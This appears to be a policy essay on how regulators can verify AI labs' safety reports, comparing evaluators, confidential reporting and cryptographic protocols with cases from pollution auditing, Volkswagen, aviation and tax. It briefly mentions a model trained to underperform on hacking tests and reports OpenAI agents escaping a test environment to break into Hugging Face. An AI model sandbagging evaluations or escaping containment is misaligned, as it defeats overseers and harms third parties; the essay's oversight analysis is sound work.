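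The experiment cannot show which of the new rules mattered most, because each treated plant got all of them at once and there were too few plants to test the rules separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. A higher fee without rechecks could end up as a kickback to the plant, and rechecks alone would leave auditors dependent on plants for their next job. Two comparisons that were not randomised give weaker evidence on accuracy pay and rechecks. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that a recheck could happen there too.

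None of the new rules gave the plants more confidentiality. The regulator still received named reports, and outsiders visited the plants to take samples. So false reporting can fall a lot without new protection for secrets, although the experiment can't show whether such protection would have helped further. The new rules also failed to bring in more reports. Each year, about 30 percent of plants under them filed no audit, even though the law allowed the regulator to close a plant for that. Under the old rules, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file.

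A regulator of AI labs could copy much of this by assigning evaluators to labs, paying them from a levy and having a second evaluator repeat one test in five. That would address a conflict of interest that METR has acknowledged in a milder form, since it depends on good relations with the labs it evaluates. An evaluator can check a test score by running the test again, but rechecking doesn't suit incident counts, because an inspector can't observe a past incident that nobody recorded. Evaluators also need time to learn how a lab's systems work, so a new random assignment every year could be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

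### Volkswagen's honest test results

In Gujarat the measurements were often false. American regulators measured Volkswagen's diesel cars accurately, but the cars behaved differently when nobody was testing them.

Software in Volkswagen's cars checked for signs of an official emissions test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the violation notice, which lists steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. A car that covers several miles without its steering wheel turning is probably on rollers in a laboratory. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software switched the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

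More careful computation would not have helped, because the test used a real car, followed the prescribed procedure and recorded the correct figures. Similarly, a model trained to do badly on tests of hacking ability would appear safe even if its scores were recorded correctly.

The people who uncovered the software weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could run cleanly, and planned to use cars sold in the United States as proof. It hired researchers at West Virginia University, who fitted measuring equipment to a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5 and drove them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens emitted far too much. A timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), from the university's emissions centre, shows how slowly matters moved after that:

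| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March to May 2013 | Researchers test the three cars on the road and in the laboratory |
| May 2014 | They submit their final report |
| December 2014 | Volkswagen gives notice of a voluntary recall |
| 3 September 2015 | Its engineers admit to California's regulator that they used a defeat device |
| 18 September 2015 | Federal and California regulators formally accuse the company |

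The EPA's own spot checks, which covered only a few dozen cars a year in a laboratory, had found nothing. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the agency warned manufacturers that it might require extra tests to look for such software.

By then, according to a summary hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars. In early 2020 the company said the scandal had cost it more than 31 billion euros. The risk of such a loss didn't deter the people responsible, presumably because they thought they were unlikely to be caught. If they put the chance at 1 percent, the expected loss from a 31 billion euro penalty would have been only 310 million. One scandal can't show how well large penalties work overall, because companies that considered cheating and decided against it don't make the news.

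The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get a Passat. An evaluator can likewise pose as an ordinary customer to test an AI model sold to the public, but not one that a lab uses only in-house.

### What pilots report when nobody will punish them

Aviation has the best-known scheme for confidential safety reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

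According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a person broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they reported the violation within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must be the person's first in five years. NASA's analysts can phone the person to clarify the report. They then remove everything that could identify anyone, return the part of the form with the person's name, and destroy the original.

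Reports grew from about 400 a month early on to 8,841 a month in 2023, and passed two million in total. They have led to 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed tarmac for usable tarmac.

As with the European aviation rules, it is hard to say how much of the growth in reports is due to confidentiality, because reporters are also protected from penalties. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* predicts a significant loss of data if the protections ended, but nobody has tried ending them. It also shows that airlines' own reporting schemes now forward about 85 percent of the reports, so some of the growth comes from easier paperwork.

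The quality of the reports is just as hard to judge. The FAA notes that nobody investigates most of them, and that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. It also thinks that some people report mainly to protect themselves. A slightly inaccurate account can still be useful because an airport can check its own markings, but there is no similar way to make up for errors in a count.

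These counts don't measure accident or error rates, because the number of reports depends on how many people choose to write as well as on how many things go wrong. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that air traffic controllers' share of reports rose from about 1 percent to about 10 percent after they got their own reporting programme. Programme officials also found their accounts more candid and detailed. Controllers' errors almost certainly had not increased tenfold. Similarly, a lab that reports 13 incidents may simply have staff who are more willing to speak up than those at a lab that reports 4.

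Surveying a random sample of people can help estimate how many incidents go unreported. The National Academies' *Sample Surveys* notes that the aviation reports are not a random sample, so they can't support valid estimates for the whole system. Police records also miss many crimes because victims never report them, so the US government interviews people in a random sample of households (about 68,000 in 2005). A regulator could likewise confidentially survey a random sample of each lab's engineers about incidents they had seen. If a lab had logged 12 incidents but the survey responses led to an estimate of 40, the regulator would know to inspect that lab.

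The aviation scheme protects individuals, and NASA notes that businesses do not file these reports. A mechanic who admits a mistake may have little to lose once the threat of punishment is gone, but a lab with a dangerous model may still lose the right to sell it. The scheme therefore offers more guidance on protecting a lab's staff than on protecting the lab. It also relies on a trusted outsider who reads every report in full, which MPC is meant to avoid. An MPC protocol could add up the reports without anyone reading them, but then nobody would have noticed the painted X. With only five labs, removing the names might not be enough, since a detailed account of an AI incident could easily identify the lab.

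### When someone else also reports the income

Tax authorities can often check a taxpayer's report against a second record, as Estonia did when it compared buyers' and sellers' invoices. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured how much difference this makes in Denmark. For the study, the tax authorities thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Evasion was close to zero for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the authorities, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported, even though the same law and penalties applied to both.

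The researchers chose whom to audit at random, so the result doesn't depend on inspectors' hunches about who cheats. However, they couldn't randomize which income had a second record, and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. Pomeranz's study of more than 400,000 firms in Chile supports the same conclusion. Announcing extra monitoring had less effect on transactions that already left a paper trail, which suggests that the trail was deterring evasion before the announcement.

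A second record works less well if it covers only part of the return. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority notified them that their declared revenue didn't match other records. Most never replied. Those that did raised their declared revenue to match the authority's figure, but they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, so each extra dollar added only 4 cents to their taxable profit.

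A lab could respond to a cloud company's bill in the same way. If the bill shows 30 units of computing that the lab has not explained, the lab can accept the figure and attribute 29 units to serving customers. The regulator would then have a correct total but a false breakdown, unless it could also check how much computing the customers used.

### Five labs instead of 473 plants

A regulator could not repeat the Gujarat experiment on the AI industry because there are too few labs. If it picked two of five labs at random and put them under new rules that had no effect, those two would still turn out to be the most truthful one time in ten.

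The regulator could randomise test results instead. Suppose each lab reports 200 scores a year, half openly and half through a confidential protocol, assigned at random. If a second evaluator repeated a fifth of the tests, the regulator would have 100 rechecked scores of each kind across the five labs. A gap in false reports as large as Gujarat's, 29 percent against 5 percent, would be very hard to attribute to chance. This would test the effect of confidentiality by itself, which none of the field studies did.

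But random rechecks, like random checks of training steps, can easily miss a single false entry. A lab that needs to change only one score, from 52 to 48 when the limit is 50, has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a recheck. A single 48 also wouldn't create a suspicious cluster of scores below the limit. The regulator would do better to repeat every test that decides whether a lab may release a model, and randomly check the rest.

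## What AI companies disclose today, and what they withhold

A regulator can require a second test before every release only if the law gives it that power. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring frontier labs to report on their models' risks. None of these laws relies on cryptography. They let labs remove secrets from what they publish and require officials to protect what they receive in confidence.

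### Three laws on safety reports

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a lab to publish a report with each new frontier model. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the largest labs must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe what part outsiders played in them. A lab may remove trade secrets before publishing, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can therefore compare a later discovery with what the lab wrote at the time. A total computed with plain MPC would not allow that comparison.

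More sensitive reports go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes one of these, an assessment every three months of the risks from models that a lab uses in-house. According to Brookings, labs must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, an incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved in-house use of a frontier model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the public cannot request these incident reports. The state may still pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, so several offices could hold copies.

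From 2027 the emergency office must also publish a yearly summary of the incidents, with the figures combined and the labs' names removed. The office thus acts as the ideal trusted party, since it reads every report and announces the total. If only one lab reports an incident that year, readers may soon work out which lab it was, even with its name removed.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

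The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how labs can comply. A lab that follows it sends the Commission's AI Office a full risk report on each of its most capable models, and may publish a shorter version without commercial secrets. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code.

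| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What labs may cut from public versions | Trade secrets and security details | Much the same | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Public-records requests | Incident reports exempt | Trade secrets exempt | Commercial interests protected unless the public interest outweighs them |
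| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but a lab would risk little money by breaking the ban. If a false statement has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the expected fine is at most $100,000, probably far less than a lab would lose by delaying a release. In Europe, a lab with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined $600 million for giving the Commission misleading information.

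The definition of an incident also leaves a large gap. OpenAI's agents once escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. The law counts an incident as critical mainly if it involves death, injury or catastrophic risk and happens while the model is not being evaluated. A lab could therefore truthfully report zero critical incidents for a quarter in which its agents had broken into another company's systems.

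### The best of 27 models

A lab that never makes a false statement can still mislead by choosing which true results to report. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model there in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images.

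To see how much a company could gain by withdrawing lower scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was probably luck, but a company that can withdraw the lower score still benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

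A margin of 20 points corresponds to a typical error of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average. Four times as many votes for each copy would halve both the typical error and this advantage.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect. It replied that all companies may test several versions, and that new votes quickly remove the bias once a model is public. For companies that tested more than ten models at once, it promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A separate rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports a simulation in which testing 50 identical copies made a negligible difference. It also criticises the paper's own simulation, with some justification, because one passage of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions and another gives 50 points for 20. Several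 of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

But nobody disputes that private testing took place. The programmer Willison found Arena's first reply disappointing because it did not address the main complaint, that companies have a reason to enter dozens of models and hide all but the best.

A lab would want to report only its lowest score on a test of dangerous skills. Suppose a model's true hacking score is 54, the limit is 50, and each run of the test has a typical error of 4 points. One run has a 16 percent chance of scoring below 50. If the lab runs the test ten times, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one run does. The lab can then report a genuine score of 48, and neither MPC nor an enclave would detect a problem. To prevent this, the regulator could make labs register each run before it starts, so that there is a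 record of the other nine.

Labs also seem to be publishing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, gave companies an average of about 40 points out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The researchers changed both the criteria and the list of companies between the two years, so part of the fall may be due to stricter marking. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

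### Evaluators inside the labs

Some labs now let outsiders see much more than they publish. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it was giving a team from METR the kind of access its employees have. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can make METR redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto its reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

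During its first long stay, METR tried to find out how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

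In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but little of what led to it. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that these redactions were made, and it lists which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the pilot with four companies earlier that year, by contrast, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the pilot's report noted.

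The stay also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's own report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, published in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

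Anthropic's public statement was not false, and a protocol that computed whether 1.97 is greater than 2 would have given the same answer. The evaluators had read the rest of the file, so they could add that the answer was very uncertain.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four evaluators are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An earlier investigation at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in, was much narrower. Three researchers spent six days at the company's offices, where they could look into seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only outside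 investigation of the incident.

Labs can also end these arrangements. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and social ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. Its only compensation from Anthropic for the research on acceleration was free use of Anthropic's models.

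Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm it has also chosen as an evaluator. Plants in Gujarat similarly paid their own auditors under the old rules there. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic adds in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

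### When a lab cannot refuse

A government can compel AI companies to disclose information that an evaluator can only request. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

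A subpoena can obtain documents that a lab wrote for its own use, often before it knew that a regulator would read them. A lab that reports 3 incidents through an MPC protocol may have emails that discuss 13. Anyone who lies under oath also risks prosecution, while a lab that enters false data in an MPC protocol may not. American law exempts documents that the FTC obtains by subpoena from freedom of information requests. But the FTC is using a power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, which is not the same as regularly supervising dangerous models.

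The European Commission's powers suit this purpose better. It can demand documents from a lab and test the model itself. It may also appoint independent experts to do the testing (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). Other industries already accept similar demands. For example, the EU requires audits of very large online platforms, and the auditors get access to source code (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*).

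### What are labs afraid of?

Labs usually cite competitors and attackers as their reasons for withholding information. Anthropic gives both reasons in its October announcement, and describes computing and training information as commercially sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues think such fears hold back evaluation. They cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a competitor that learns a new method can save a lot of computing. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in its paper on that model, but left GPT-4's architecture out of the GPT-4 report, citing the "competitive landscape".

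Evaluators have secrets too, so Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. A lab wants to monitor evaluators to make sure they stay within agreed limits, but doing so can reveal their test questions. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current practice protects the lab better than the evaluators, because evaluations are voluntary and the lab can withdraw.

Anthropic's redactions fit the leak explanation fairly well. The company let METR publish the awkward conclusion that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, but removed evidence that it said could help other developers. A company concerned mainly with its reputation would have preferred to remove the conclusion. But Anthropic's chief executive had already warned publicly about AI speeding up AI research, so the conclusion may not have been very embarrassing.

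Privacy tools have also let outside researchers study at least one platform without seeing its real data. Beers and Toner describe a trial in which researchers examined the recommendations of the video platform Dailymotion. They wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion ran it on the real data, which avoided a long legal review. The researchers found that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. However, Dailymotion had approved the question beforehand, and it might have been less willing to approve one if it expected the answer to reflect badly on it.

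The risk of leaking trade secrets is a weaker explanation for other omissions. Had Meta published the scores of 26 unreleased models, its competitors would have learned very little about how to build one. It is also unclear how a competitor could use Anthropic's private remark that its speed-up might exceed 2. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could already remove any secret from the investigators' report, so fear of publication does not explain why it also limited them to seven questions. It may have worried about what the investigators themselves would learn, or wanted to keep the investigation short.

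Legal liability gives labs another reason to withhold information. Bucknall and colleagues note that a lab may hide its training data to defend itself against copyright claims or to conceal that it handled data improperly. MPC would not remove this fear, because the protocol's output is itself what harms the lab. If a protocol proves to a publisher that a lab trained its model on a certain book, keeping the other books hidden hardly helps the lab.

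*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety audits are feasible, since companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. This practice also suggests that companies can accept some risk of a leak when they want an investment or the law requires an audit. If so, a lab that refuses a safety audit may simply have less to gain from it than from these other disclosures.

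Fear of leaks probably explains much of what labs withhold about how they build models, but far less of what they withhold about bad results. California could test this by comparing labs' public reports with the confidential ones they have been able to send the state since January 2026. If leaks were the main obstacle to disclosure, the confidential reports should be much more candid. Outsiders can't check whether they are, because the law keeps the incident reports from the public to encourage candour.

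### An inspector or a protocol?

An evaluator inside a lab can follow up unexpected findings, while a protocol can compute only what its designers thought to ask for. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. For an earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages missing from the public report, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers presumably thought of many of those questions only as they read.

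How much it helps an auditor to see inside a model depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model each could see. For estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and computing power helped more than seeing its internals. But seeing the internals was decisive when a developer might have passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. MPC or an enclave could run such a check without showing the evaluator the internals, but only if someone had designed the check beforehand.

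Friendships at the lab or hopes of being invited back can't influence a protocol, but the lab still has to agree to run it. Human evaluators, however, can resign or complain in public if a lab obstructs them. Readers could learn from METR's statement about the redactions how much they were missing, but they can't tell from an MPC total whether a lab has left something out.

Cryptography is clearly better at preventing leaks, but a few inspectors may add little risk for a lab that already trusts its own staff. If 3,000 employees have similar access and each person is equally likely to leak, six more people raise the risk by 0.2 percent. This calculation understates the risk from evaluators who work for several labs, because METR's staff could unintentionally carry an idea from Anthropic to OpenAI. A lab can reduce that risk by letting only some evaluators see its most valuable methods, and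 Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site reading under strict non-disclosure agreements.

Even deep access does not yet let auditors rule out deception. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit assurance. The best current practice reaches the first, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. They consider the third and fourth infeasible for now, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out that a lab had deceived them about something important.

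A regulator could combine the two approaches. An evaluator inside each lab would read the incident log, ask staff about events missing from it, and sign the count. The protocol would accept only signed counts and reveal only their total. This uses Goldreich's exception for inputs that others can verify. The signature would be only as reliable as the evaluator is independent, so the regulator, not the lab, would have to choose and pay the evaluator.
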